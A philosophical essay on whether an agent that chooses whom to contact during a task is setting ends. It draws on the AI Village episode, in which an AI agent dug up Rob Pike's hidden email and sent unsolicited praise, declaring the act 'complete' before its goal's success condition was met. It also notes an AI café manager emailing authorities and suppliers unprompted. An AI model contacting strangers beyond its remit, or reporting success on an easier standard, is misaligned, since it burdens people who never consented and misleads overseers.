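# Why choosing whom to involve in a task amounts to setting ends

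## The claim, and an AI agent that wrote to strangers

When one person does a job for another, lawyers and economists call the one who assigns the job the *principal* and the one who does it the *agent*. An agent can be a solicitor, a secretary, a friend doing a favour or an AI system with its own email account. A *third party* is anyone else who had no part in the task as the principal gave it. During a job, an agent sometimes decides that a third party could help or ought to know something, and contacts them without the principal asking for it. Such contact is called *outreach*.

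Outreach looks like a question of method. The principal sets an *end*, which is what the action is for and what would count as its success. The agent then picks the *means*, which are whatever it does or uses for the sake of that end. Philosophers disagree about where the line between the two falls, but ordinary cases are clear. If the end is to reach the hospital, taking the bus is a means, and on this picture so is ringing a neighbour for a lift.

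The opposing view is that people differ from buses in ways that matter. Contacting a person can create obligations, affects someone who never agreed to it, and often can't be undone. The recipient will also usually assume that the message comes from the principal. Someone has to decide whether the contact is worth these effects, and if the principal hasn't, the agent will. The strongest version of the view is that an agent that chooses whom to involve is choosing part of what the task is for, and is therefore setting an end, which most people would expect the principal to do.

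### The AI Village emails

A public quarrel over this broke out at Christmas 2025. In the AI Village, a project of the American non-profit Sage, AI models from several companies work for a few hours each weekday. Each has its own computer and Gmail account, and they all share a group chat. Sage gives them a goal, usually a new one every week, and then mostly leaves them alone to see what happens.

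On 22 December the goal for the ten agents was to "do random acts of kindness". AI Digest's page for that week, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes the organisers' full message. They wanted as many acts as possible, towards "a variety of different humans", and would count an act only once the agents had confirmation that the person appreciated it. The organisers had therefore invited contact with people in general, so the emails that followed are not a pure case of unprompted outreach. But they left the agents to decide whom to be kind to and how, and one thing the agents chose was to send thank-you emails to strangers. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Sage's review of the year, mentions that the agents also gave technical support and responded to viewers who, unlike the strangers, had made requests.

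One of the strangers was Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, worked out how the email reached Pike. He downloaded the data behind the project's public replay page and had an AI coding tool extract the entries about Pike. The entries are the progress notes of one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

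At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day the agent noted that it had found Pike's address. Many programmers hide their email on the code-sharing site GitHub, but anyone can find the email of a code change's author by adding ".patch" to the change's web address. The agent had done this with a change to Go. Its session ran out after it had typed the address into the "To" field, but by 18:42 it had added a subject line and six paragraphs about Pike's career. At 18:43 it reported that it had clicked Send and seen the number of messages in its Sent folder rise from 58 to 59, and it declared "Act #3 COMPLETE". The first two acts that morning had been emails to Anders Hejlsberg and to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. For the fourth it was considering Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds or Ken Thompson.

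None of the published entries mentions whether Pike would want such a message. The agent did take some care to check that the email had been sent, following a routine the agents called Law M. By the organisers' own standard, Act #3 was not complete, because nobody had heard from Pike.

They soon heard from Pike, who posted the email on Bluesky with a lot of swearing and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He was furious at an industry that, as he saw it, spends trillions on toxic equipment and blows up society, then has a machine thank him for striving for simpler software. Very little of his post was about the interruption.

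He was not the only one who objected. The agents sent hundreds of these emails over the week, according to AI Digest, and the developer Dan Abramov wrote back asking one of them to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." The only confirmed warm response by Christmas Day had come from someone with a chair-caning business. The account of the week that describes these replies was written by a language model and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Its times are unreliable, since it puts the complaints at 18:10, about eighteen minutes before the email to van Rossum was sent, according to the agent's own notes.

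Willison's objection was narrower than Pike's. He thought it interesting to test what agents do with vague goals, but he minded that the test took up the time of people who had nothing to do with it. Tekofsky's main worry in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* had been errors in an earlier batch of emails to charities and journalists. Willison considered errors irrelevant to his objection, which was to letting agents write to real people with no human review. He wrote that a decision to approach a stranger and take time out of their day "needs to remain a uniquely human ...".

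Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied on Twitter, and Willison added the reply to his post. Binksmith said the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really grappled with the question. He thought the time wasted would be "pretty minimal". But Pike had taken it badly and other people's reactions were more negative than the team would have predicted, so the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email, a change he conceded should probably have come sooner. He also defended the project, and *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, by Hawking, quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

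Binksmith is probably right about the time lost. A thank-you note takes very little time to read, and a few hundred of them add up to a few hours spread over a few hundred people. But Pike's complaint was hardly about time, so this estimate does not answer it. The organisers also misjudged how the recipients would feel, even though they had watched these agents for months. This suggests that the agents were not well placed to predict the reaction from the facts available either.

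Willison's rule needs sharpening too. People did set the goal and hand out the Gmail accounts, so he must mean that a person should decide about the particular recipient. That would also rule out a kind of email that Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, says he now gets far more of, apparently from people who tell an AI to find 500 writers and bloggers and send each a customised plug for some new project. There the principal explicitly asks for contact but leaves the choice of people to the AI. Human judgement may be necessary for decent outreach, but it is plainly not enough. According to Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond*, Pike himself, more than four decades ago, designed a program that posted machine-made text to an online discussion group for single people and fooled many of them.

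The Village has since moved most of the way to Willison's position. On 26 December the organisers barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not written first. The agents switched to preparing code contributions for other people's projects, and within the hour the organisers barred those too. If the AI-written summary on AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) is accurate, the organisers introduced a tool for requesting approval in April 2026, but a bug lost the first day's requests and approvals were slow. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now submit the recipient and content of a message, and staff approve it only if it would give the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

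His reason for the tool is that agents often overestimated how much their messages were worth to people, or didn't consider it. That reason would no longer apply if agents got better at judging, but Willison's appeal to what is "uniquely human" still would.

Willison's later writing is more practical. In May 2026 he wrote about a Stockholm café that the company Andon Labs had put under an AI manager named Mona. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to fix its own mistaken orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, found this much worse than the email to Pike and concluded that operators should keep a human in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people. But when the task is to run a café, applying for a permit and correcting an order are clearly means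 to that end. Willison objects to the burden on people who never opted in, and that objection holds whether or not Mona set any ends.

Tekofsky warns that the Village, which runs a single copy of each model, gives existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. The Christmas case is therefore good evidence that an agent with a vague goal can act this way, but it doesn't show how often one would.

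### A father's operation

Kindness is an unusually open-ended goal, and assistants are almost never given a task like it. A more ordinary task makes a better test, so here is an invented example.

A woman's father is having an operation on Friday. She asks her assistant, who might be a human being or an AI system, to arrange help for him afterwards. The assistant could book a paid carer, ask a neighbour to look in on him, write to his estranged other daughter, or call social services. The woman has not mentioned any of these people or said what her father would like.

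Any of the four might get the father his help, so each is a possible way to meet the stated goal, but they differ in most other respects. Carers sell their time and expect strangers to call. The neighbour would be helping unpaid and may find it hard to refuse. A letter to the estranged daughter would tell her about an operation that her father may have wanted to keep from her, and social services may open a file if contacted.

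### The argument and its three conclusions

With both cases in hand, the argument that outreach sets ends runs as follows.

1. Contact with a third party creates obligations, imposes on someone who has not agreed, often cannot be reversed, and speaks for the principal.
2. The assigned goal does not tell the agent how to weigh these things against the good that the contact would do.
3. So an agent that decides whether to make contact, and with whom, makes a value-laden choice.
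4. So the agent sets an end.

A *value-laden choice*, in line 3, is a choice that the assigned goal and the facts together cannot settle, so somebody must weigh goods or interests against each other. An *end-setting choice*, which line 4 requires, adds, replaces or specifies something to pursue for its own sake or as part of what success means. To specify an end is to make a vague one definite enough to act on, for example by deciding what "kindness" will mean in practice this week.

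The argument can stop at any of three conclusions, and people who agree with part of it often sound as if they agree with all of it. The weakest conclusion is that outreach has moral drawbacks, which requires only part of line 1. The examples of Pike, Abramov and van Rossum are enough to show that contact can burden the recipient, and Binksmith's defence was that the burden was small. Willison's position on the café requires only this conclusion.

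The conclusion that outreach is value-laden depends on line 2. "Arrange help for my father" doesn't specify how to weigh a neighbour's free evenings against a carer's fee, or the father's privacy against his safety. The downsides of outreach alone do not prove the point. If the woman had added that money was no object and that nobody in the family was to know, writing to the estranged daughter would have the same downsides, but her instructions would already have settled the choice. An assistant who has worked for her for twenty years may know what she would say without asking. In that case, the facts include her own weighing, and the assistant merely applies it. Line 2 is not even clearly true of the Village. The organisers had said that an act counted only if the recipient appreciated it, which is a reasonable start on how to weigh a stranger's interests. One can read the whole episode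 as an agent ignoring its instructions and choosing a poor means.

The third conclusion, that outreach sets ends, is the most disputed, because line 4 follows from line 3 only with a further premise, that weighing goods during a task changes what the task is for. Suppose the assistant thinks of the neighbour at eleven at night and puts off ringing her until morning. It has weighed her sleep against a quicker answer, and neither the woman's request nor the facts determined how to weigh them. But its only aim is still to get help for the father.

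Other choices in the two cases fit line 4 better. An agent that is given a goal like kindness and chooses to send thank-you letters to famous programmers seems to have decided what the goal means. An assistant that writes to the estranged daughter partly hoping the two will make up has added something the woman never asked for. But an assistant that only wanted help on Friday could send the same letter, so we can't tell from the letter alone whether the assistant added anything.

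## What it is to set an end and what it is to choose a means

Whether the assistant who wrote to the estranged daughter added anything to the task depends on what separates setting an end from choosing a means. The usual starting point is Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which seems to leave little room for an agent to set ends in the middle of a task. "We deliberate not about ends but about means," Aristotle writes. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and work out how to achieve it.

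He describes this as working backwards. If several means would achieve the end, people consider which would achieve it most easily and best. If only one would, they consider how to get it, then how to get whatever that requires, until they reach something they can do now. The step they find last is the one they take first. If they hit an impossibility, such as needing money they can't get, they give up. The woman's assistant might reason like this: her father needs someone in the house on Friday evening, a carer could be there, an agency could send one, and the agency is open, so the assistant can phone it now.

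Involving other people fits this scheme easily. Aristotle counts as possible whatever our own efforts might bring about, which in a sense includes what our friends might bring about, because we set things going. On this picture, ringing the neighbour is a step like any other. But Aristotle is talking about friends, and about people pursuing their own ends, so his remark gives only limited support for applying this view to an agent that writes to strangers on someone else's behalf.

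Aristotle excludes ends from deliberation because deliberation has to stop somewhere, or it would go on to infinity. That is true, but it only shows that each stretch of deliberation must take something for granted. A doctor who takes healing for granted while treating a patient can still deliberate later about whether to stay in medicine.

### Instruments and ingredients

The English word "means" also makes Aristotle sound narrower than he may have been. In one translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, choice is concerned with means. In another, it is concerned with "what brings about ends", and the Greek is closer to "the things toward the end". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that this phrase covers two relations. Something can be toward an end by causing a result that was already definite, as a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain. It can also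 be toward an end by being part of it, so that its existence partly or wholly achieves the end. Wiggins calls this a constituent of the end.

Suppose someone wants a good evening with old friends. The train they take there is an instrument, and they could drive instead and lose nothing. The dinner is a constituent, because the good evening consists of eating and talking together. If they go to a concert instead, they may still have a good evening, but a different one.

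If deliberation covers the constituents of an end, Aristotle's doctor has to consider what healing consists in as well as which drugs to use. For a ninety-year-old with a broken hip, healing might consist in getting her to walk again or in keeping her comfortable at home, and knowing pharmacology isn't enough to decide between them. In making that choice, the doctor still isn't deliberating about whether to heal.

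Wiggins has a good argument that Aristotle meant something like this. Aristotle thinks that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. That would be odd if choice were only about instruments, since a self-indulgent man may know well which instruments work. His choices reveal his mistaken idea of what to live for. Aristotle also defines practical wisdom as deliberating well about what contributes to the good life in general, as opposed to health or strength. It's hard to see how anyone could do that by looking only for instruments, because "the good life" is too indefinite to have instruments until one has decided what goes into it. Wiggins concludes that for Aristotle specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem, and a job for practical wisdom. Scholars still dispute this reading, but the distinction between instruments and constituents is useful either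 way.

In "Deliberation Is of Ends", the twentieth-century moral philosopher Aurel Kolnai directly contradicted Aristotle. He argued, roughly, that people deliberate in earnest when several things they value compete, and that a choice between two means is often hard because the means affect other ends. In its broadest form, this view would rescue the argument that outreach sets ends. The weak point in that argument was the step from "the agent weighs goods" to "the agent sets an end", which looks much easier to justify if all weighing is deliberation about ends.

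The distinction between setting an end and choosing a means still holds, because a person can deliberate about ends without setting any. Someone torn between a cheap flight and a comfortable one wants both to save money and to be comfortable, and still wants both after booking. They have ranked the two ends for that occasion but haven't acquired a new one.

There may be another reason why people move from "this raises a moral question" to "this must be a question of ends". In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Henry Richardson's 1994 book, Garver points out that if we deliberate only about means, the choice of means becomes rational but amoral. Anyone who half believes this, and then notices that ringing a tired neighbour at eleven at night raises a moral question, will conclude that ringing her can't be a mere choice of means. But we should instead reject the maxim that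 we deliberate only about means, because how much to pay a carer is a moral question about means.

### Making a vague end definite

Richardson (1994) gives an account of how people reason from a vague end to a definite one. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of the book, he treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, and distinguishes it from deducing an action from a rule and from looking for means to an end. He argues that people cannot deduce what to do from the ends they start with, because those ends are not "absolute", meaning that they need not apply to every possible act.

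A retired maths teacher, for example, might want to do some good in his town. He can't deduce an action from that end, since he never undertook to do every possible good thing there. He can't look for the most efficient means either, because he has no definite result in mind, so he first has to narrow his end.

He could drive patients to hospital, help at the food bank, or teach children who have fallen behind in maths. He chooses to teach the children because he knows how and never had enough time for them when he was working. His end is now to help children in the town who struggle with maths. Anything that achieves this end also achieves his old end of doing the town some good, but the reverse isn't true. Driving patients to hospital, for example, would have done the town some good but wouldn't help these children with maths.

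Then he remembers that he has promised his wife their afternoons. He doesn't need to weigh the promise against teaching the children, because he can keep both by narrowing the end once more, to teaching them in the mornings.

Questions of means come up only now. He has to find out which school wants volunteers, whom to ask there, what checks he must pass and which bus to take. He can settle most of these by looking things up.

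He can also now fail in a way he couldn't when he started. If the children are no better at maths after a year, he has failed, however well the food bank is doing.

Richardson expects a sceptic to call this a "purely verbal victory". The sceptic grants that people deliberate about ends but denies that such deliberation can be rational, since nothing seems to make one specification better than another. Richardson had already taken up the problem in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*. His answer, which draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, is to look for the specification that fits best with all the other ends that bear on it, some of which conflict. In the example, the specification has to fit with the promise to the wife, which gives the teacher a reason not to teach in the afternoons. But the promise doesn't count against driving patients in the mornings, and he might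 have specified his end that way just as reasonably.

### Plans with gaps in them

People also fill in their plans as they go, often without setting a new end. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on the observation that plans are usually partial. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening without having decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. Because of this intention, he has to find a way to get there. The intention and his other plans together limit his options, since the afternoon limousine would make him miss a meeting with an old friend. That leaves a cab or the bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

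Bratman's choice of how to get to the airport is a counterexample to the premise that weighing goods during a task changes what the task is for. His intention to fly home doesn't settle which transport to take, and he weighs several goods in choosing, but the purpose of the ride is still to get to the airport. A defender of the premise could answer that Bratman is weighing his own money against his own convenience, whereas an assistant would be weighing somebody else's. That is a good reason for an assistant to find out what the traveller prefers. But even if the assistant booked a cab without asking, the traveller would still be going to the airport in order to fly home.

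Bratman needed a way to tell what people intend from what they only expect to happen, and his account has three marks of an intended result:

- It poses further problems of means. Someone who intends a result is disposed to work out how to bring it about.
- It rules out conflicting intentions. Someone who means to see a friend at three won't also plan to be on the three o'clock limousine.
- It controls conduct. When the time comes, the person at least tries. Cohen and Levesque, two AI researchers whose formal theory of intention follows Bratman's, add that people keep track of whether they are succeeding and tend to try again if they fail.

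An expected side effect lacks these marks. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) imagines running a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. One sign that he doesn't intend to wear them down is that he has no inclination to think about how to do it. If they weren't worn after the race, that would give him no reason to keep running.

Bratman's best-known example, from a 1987 book, compares two bombers. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and frighten the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He holds that only Terror Bomber intends the deaths. If the school closed for a holiday, Terror Bomber would have to find another target or another day, while Strategic Bomber would go ahead as planned and might be relieved.

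Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story leaves out too much of what the two pilots believe. Perhaps Strategic Bomber avoids the worse plan only because she doesn't believe that killing children would weaken the enemy. If she had believed it, she might have acted just like Terror Bomber. Di Nucci is attacking the moral principle that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it on purpose, and his objection doesn't show that the marks themselves are mistaken. But it is a useful warning for anyone judging an assistant by its emails, because what an agent intends on one occasion is poor evidence of what it would do if it believed something else.

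Calling an effect a side effect doesn't excuse the agent, either. Bratman allows that if the sneakers were a family heirloom, and he noticed as he ran that he was ruining them, he would be wearing them down intentionally even though he didn't intend to. Similarly, an assistant that knows its phone call will wake the neighbour is responsible for waking her, even though that wasn't its aim.

### Three tests

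These distinctions yield three tests for a choice that an agent makes during a task.

1. **The ranking test.** Do the assigned goal and the facts together rank the options? If they don't, the choice is value-laden.
2. **The success test.** Does the choice settle, at least partly, what success consists in? If it does, the agent has specified an end.
3. **The pursuit test.** Does the agent go on to pursue a result that was no part of the task, with Bratman's marks, and would it continue if the result stopped helping with the task? If so, the agent has added an end.

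The second half of the pursuit test is necessary because Bratman's marks fit means as well as ends. A runner who intends to get to the track by nine will check the timetable, turn down a breakfast invitation and call a taxi if the bus doesn't come. Getting there by nine bears all three marks, but, as Bratman notes, the runner doesn't want it as an end. If the organisers moved the start to noon, arriving by nine would no longer matter to the runner.

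The philosopher John Kleinig distinguishes final ends from intermediate ends, which people pursue for the sake of something further. Being at the track by nine is an intermediate end. If intermediate ends counted here, everyone who adopts a means would be setting an end, and the claim that outreach sets ends would be trivially true. People who object to an agent setting ends presumably don't object to it having intermediate ends, such as getting the agency to pick up the phone.

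A choice can be value-laden without setting an end. Suppose the assistant has found two carers for the father. One is cheaper, and the other has more experience with people just out of surgery. The woman hasn't mentioned a budget, and her assistant doesn't know her well enough to guess. No fact about the carers will show how much the extra experience is worth to her, so the goal and the facts don't determine which carer is better. But with either carer, the assistant's only goal is still to have her father looked after. Lawyers draw a related distinction between a client's objectives and the means of reaching them. When scientists decide how much evidence is enough, they weigh values without changing the question they are studying.

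Conversely, an assistant can add an end without making a value-laden choice about whom to contact. Suppose the woman herself tells the assistant to write to her sister, so it has no options to rank. While writing, the assistant decides to reconcile the sister with her father, and it keeps working on that after it has found him a carer. So line 4 of the argument neither follows from line 3 nor depends on it.

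The letter that the assistant sent without being asked looked the same whether it hoped for a reconciliation or only for help on Friday, but the pursuit test helps distinguish the two by what the assistant would do next. If the daughter wrote back that she lived too far away to help, an assistant that only wanted help would thank her and try someone else. One that wanted a reconciliation might suggest a visit at Christmas. It might also avoid booking a carer for the one weekend when the daughter could come, so that she could fill in. But an assistant might also suggest the visit because it believed the woman would want it to, so one would have to know its reasons to be sure.

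### The carer and the kind email

Suppose the hospital has told the woman that her father will need someone to help him wash and cook for two weeks. She passes this on to the assistant, which books a carer through an agency. As the two candidates showed, the booking may well be value-laden, but it doesn't settle what counts as success, because the hospital's advice already did. The assistant will show Bratman's marks by arranging a key for the carer, turning down a second agency and ringing again if nobody confirms. But it would cancel the carer if the surgeon cancelled the operation, so the booking is a means, even though it brings in somebody from outside.

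Without the hospital's advice, the assistant would also have had to decide what "help" meant. It might mean nursing, cooking, or company in the evenings, and choosing among these would specify the end, even if the assistant then contacted nobody and ordered a week's worth of frozen meals.

The AI Village gave its agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. An email to Rob Pike was supposed to be the kindness itself, whereas a call to an agency causes help to arrive later. In Wiggins's terms, the email was a constituent of the end. Since an act of kindness is always kindness to somebody, the recipient is a constituent too. This is the best reason for thinking that an agent that chose the recipients was deciding what the week's success would consist in.

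The fact that something is an ingredient of an end isn't a conclusive reason to think that choosing it specifies an end. If someone sends a friend out for six apples, each apple is an ingredient of the six, but nobody would say that the friend specifies an end by taking one apple rather than the one next to it. The organisers wanted many acts for many different people, and choosing Pike may have been like choosing one of the apples.

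This comparison works better for some of the choices than for others. Choosing Pike over the other eminent programmers it wrote to or considered was probably like picking an apple, and didn't specify the agent's end. But the agent had earlier decided, in effect, that kindness meant expressing admiration to people who were already widely admired, rather than, say, helping viewers who had asked for something. These different ideas of kindness lead to different ideas of a good week, so choosing that kind of recipient does seem to specify the end.

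Some of what the agent did wasn't specification. In the teacher's case, whatever achieved the narrower end also achieved the original one. But sending an email doesn't guarantee that the recipient will appreciate it, as Pike's reaction showed. If the agent meant it when it said the act was complete once the email was sent, it had replaced part of the organisers' standard for success with an easier one.

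The pursuit test gives less evidence that the agent set an end. The agent's persistence in getting the email to Pike shows that it intended to send it, but nothing in its published notes suggests that it wanted Pike thanked for any reason beyond the week's goal. The agents' switch to code contributions after the email ban is only weak evidence that the emails merely served that goal, because an obedient agent would have stopped emailing whatever its end was.

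### Interpreting someone else's end

An obvious objection is that an agent can specify an end without setting it. The organisers wanted kindness, and the agent had to work out what that meant in practice, so perhaps it only interpreted an end that was theirs throughout. Someone who is told to get something nice for dinner and comes home with fish has understood the request, and it would be strange to say they had set the household's ends.

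This is right about many cases. If the cook had fish in mind, or would have said fish if asked, then the shopper who bought fish interpreted the request correctly. A long-serving assistant can often do the same. In such cases the more specific end was already the principal's, and the agent only discovered it.

But an interpretation can be correct only if there is something for it to match, and sometimes there isn't. Suppose the retired teacher, before he had thought about any of this, asks his daughter to find him something useful to do in the town. She could sign him up with the school or as a hospital driver. Both are useful and leave his afternoons free, and he has no preference yet, so even a careful reading of his request won't tell her which to choose. If she picks the school, she sets a new end for him.

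There may be no fact about what the teacher really wants, however well his daughter knows him. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, which gives a qualified defence of the philosopher Bernard Williams's view, reports that he thought what a person has reason to do is essentially indeterminate. One source of this indeterminacy is that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. If that is correct, the teacher could deliberate without error and arrive at either the school or the hospital, so his daughter can't discover a preference that he would form only by deliberating.

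So the objection succeeds where the principal's wishes favour one reading, but not where several fit equally well. In the Village, the organisers' message was clear about when an act counted as done, and the agent misread it. But the message left open whether kindness should go to people one admires or to people who need something, and reading it more carefully would not have settled that.

A principal may leave such things open on purpose. The Village's organisers did so to see what agents make of open-ended goals, and the teacher may be happy for his daughter to surprise him. An agent with that permission still specifies the end, but it doesn't take the decision away from anyone. Without permission, an agent has a harder time specifying an end well than the person whose end it is. By Richardson's standard, a good specification fits with the person's other ends, and the teacher knows about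 the promise to his wife. His daughter may not, and if she doesn't ask him, she could easily sign him up for the afternoons.

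## How contacting someone creates obligations

Suppose the retired teacher's daughter does sign him up for the afternoons. A teacher at the school now expects him on Tuesday at two and has told three children that someone is coming to help them with fractions. He never agreed to this, but he can't decently stay at home with his wife. He has to turn up or phone the school to back out, and his daughter owes him an explanation. None of these obligations would exist if she had only read about the school on its website.

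The argument that outreach sets ends begins with the obligations that contact can create for three parties. The recipient of a message may have to consider it, answer it, help, keep its contents private, or report it to someone. The principal may have to be truthful with the recipient, follow up, and make good any loss to people who relied on the message. The agent who sent it may owe something to both. These obligations range from heavy duties to little more than good manners. Philosophers disagree about whether a simple request, the most familiar source of such obligations, creates any.

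### Asking someone to read a draft

The philosopher David Enoch opens *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) with a puzzle. He is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't particularly interest his colleague, so the colleague has no reason to read the draft. Once Enoch asks the colleague to look at it, the colleague has a reason to do so. The paper hasn't improved, so the reason seems to come from the request.

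To explain this, Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, separates three ways of giving someone a reason:

- **Epistemic:** One person points out a reason that the other had all along. Enoch imagines that he is about to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him, until a friend mentions what the scene would do to the department.
- **Triggering:** Someone changes the facts so that a standing reason now applies. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, because they already had a reason to save money.
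- **Robust:** Someone gives a reason by communicating the intention to give it, as Enoch does when he asks for comments on his draft.

The grocer needn't intend to give anyone a reason. But according to Enoch, someone who makes a request intends to give the other person a reason, intends that person to recognise this intention, and intends the reason to depend on that recognition. Suppose the colleague doesn't care about Enoch but knows that the head of department overheard him, and reads the draft to please her. Enoch gets his comments, but his request has worked only as an incentive, which isn't what he intended.

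Having these intentions isn't enough to create a reason. In a case Enoch borrows, a brutal dictator's son gives someone an order, and the father will punish innocent people if that person disobeys. The boy intends to give the person a reason to obey and succeeds, but the reason is to protect the innocent people, and his orders give no reason on their own. A request works as intended only if there is already a reason to do what the requester asks, within limits. Enoch therefore concludes that requests are a special case of triggering after all. Asking the colleague works because colleagues already have some reason to do each other small favours on request.

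Many philosophers say that people who make requests exercise a *normative power*, the ability to change what someone has reason or duty to do by communicating the intention to do so. The standard example is promising, in which people bind themselves. A request instead gives the other person a reason or duty.

### A stranger's assistant asks a favour

To see what the rival accounts imply about contacting someone, suppose the father's neighbour moved in last month. She has nodded to him over the fence but has never met the woman who wants help for him. The woman's assistant, unprompted, writes to tell the neighbour that the father is having an operation on Friday and to ask her to look in on him that evening. The neighbour would much rather not have received the letter.

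On Enoch's account, the neighbour has a new reason to go only if she already had a reason to do what people in the woman's position ask. Enoch suggests that a stranger who asked him to read her draft might not give him any reason to read it. Looking in on an old man next door is more urgent than reading a draft, so perhaps a stranger's request could give the neighbour a reason to do that. But the woman hasn't asked. She may not even know that the neighbour exists, and if she doesn't, she can't intend to give her a reason. If anyone has made a request, it is the assistant, and people have even less standing reason to do favours for a stranger's assistant than for the stranger. If the assistant is an AI system, it's also disputable whether it has the intentions that Enoch requires.

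Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, accepts most of Enoch's account but thinks it fails to explain why people are free to turn requests down. In his main example, Sioned is running for election and wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign. Ffion knows this but hasn't offered, because the job would take a lot of time from her work and family. When Sioned asks, Ffion has a reason to help that she didn't have before, though she still doesn't have to do it.

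On Lewis's account, a request creates a reason only if the recipient places enough "discretionary value" in the person making it, meaning affection, admiration, pity, or some other favourable attitude that nobody is entitled to demand. Without such an attitude, the request "fails entirely" and doesn't create even a weak reason.

So if the neighbour feels nothing for the woman, the assistant's request gives her no reason to go. The father's need may still give her one, but it would have done so equally if she had seen him come home with his arm in a sling. Lewis does allow for what he calls entreaties, in which someone tries to bring about the attitude while making the request. For example, a woman who urgently needs to hide knocks at a stranger's door, looks her in the eye and asks to come in without saying why. The assistant could try something similar by writing about how worried the woman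 is. Awkwardly, an assistant that writes moving letters could then give people more reasons than one that writes plainly, even if the letters were entirely its own idea.

Mossé gives strangers' requests more weight in *How Requests Create Reasons*. Nobody has to help every lost person in the subway, and someone who walks past one can think, "I'll help the next one." But if the lost person asks for directions, that excuse no longer works, and the passer-by must either help or have a reason for not helping on this occasion.

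Mossé explains this by appealing to *imperfect duties*, such as the duty to help others, which leave people a lot of latitude about when and how to comply. The latitude is valuable because it leaves people room for their own lives, but it also lets them put off helping indefinitely. A request makes the duty specific by picking out one person and one occasion. It creates a reason only if the recipient already has an imperfect duty to do that kind of thing and the requester is among those the duty is meant to benefit. This is why asking someone to commit murder creates no reason to do it.

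The neighbour is worse off on this account than on Lewis's. She presumably has some duty to help people around her, and looking in on an old man falls under it. Before the letter, she could have met that duty by helping someone else next month, but now she needs a reason for not helping him on Friday. Mossé adds that if someone ignores a request and the reason it creates, they wrong the person who made it.

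However, part of Mossé's case for the power to request does not apply when an assistant writes on its own initiative. People who accept help depend on the helper and owe a favour in return, so they have an interest in deciding whether to accept it, and the power to request gives them that control. If the assistant writes without telling the woman, she has no such control, and she and her father may owe a favour to somebody they never chose to ask. Mossé's account covers only requests that people make on their own behalf. Mossé notes that asking for others can be meddlesome, but does not settle when it is permissible. The account therefore gives only doubtful support to the idea that an assistant's unprompted request puts the neighbour under an obligation.

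The choice of whom to ask matters because requests can distribute burdens unfairly, as Mossé accepts. When children almost always ask their mother for help rather than their father, or students more often take their troubles to women teachers, the mothers and teachers face social pressure and also acquire more genuine reasons to help than other people have. This is part of what makes the arrangement unfair. An assistant seeking a quick yes has an incentive to write to the most obliging person in the street, who may well be the person everyone else asks too.

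Mossé also describes ways to escape such reasons. People may be entitled to disregard somebody who keeps asking for help and never returns it. They can also have a justified standing policy. For example, someone who researches charities and gives online acquires no new reason to give from a collector outside the grocery store. Writers who get AI-customised emails from strangers asking them to promote a project can adopt a policy of never doing so on request. If the policy is justified, the emails give them no reason to promote anything. The neighbour probably has no policy on helping convalescents, so this exception is unlikely to apply to them.

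Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, denies that requests create reasons. He defends the "epistemic account", which he admits almost nobody likes. On this account, when someone at dinner asks for the salt, the others learn that she wants it. Their reason to pass it is that she wants it, and they would have had the same reason if they had found out another way.

Weltman tests this with an example in which a party host announces that, for the night, his requests and his wishes will express exactly the same strength of desire. Later the host requests the carrot on a guest's left and expresses a wish for the one on the guest's right. The guest is right-handed and has time to pass only one. Weltman thinks the guest should pass the one on the right because it's easier, which suggests that a request carries no more weight than an equally strong wish. He concedes that he has no further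 argument for this verdict, and people who think requests have a force of their own may not share it.

He has a better answer to cases like Sioned's, in which the other person seems to learn nothing new from the request. A request nearly always conveys something, if only that the person making it cares enough to ask. Ffion knew that Sioned wanted her help, but she may not have known that Sioned wanted it enough to ask despite her pride.

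If Weltman is right, the neighbour should treat the assistant's letter as evidence. He points out that a request to collect somebody else's child from school suggests an emergency, while the same request from one's spouse doesn't. The neighbour might likewise assume that a family who writes to a stranger must be desperate. But the woman may have a cousin who is happy to come, and she may not want the neighbours involved.

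Weltman discusses a simpler version of this mistake. Someone asks Val for a book only because another person has offered him five dollars to ask. Val doesn't know this and gives him the book. Val has a subjective reason to hand it over, based on what Val justifiably believes, but no objective reason, since nobody wants the book. Similarly, the neighbour could reasonably give up her Friday evening for people who would have preferred her to stay at home.

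Weltman's account places the least obligation on the neighbour but more responsibility on the people who wrote to her. He says that people who make a request are partly responsible when somebody acts on it, in a way that people who merely express a wish are not. On his view, the assistant can't oblige the neighbour to do anything just by asking her in a letter, but it is still answerable for her wasted evening.

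### Messages that ask for nothing

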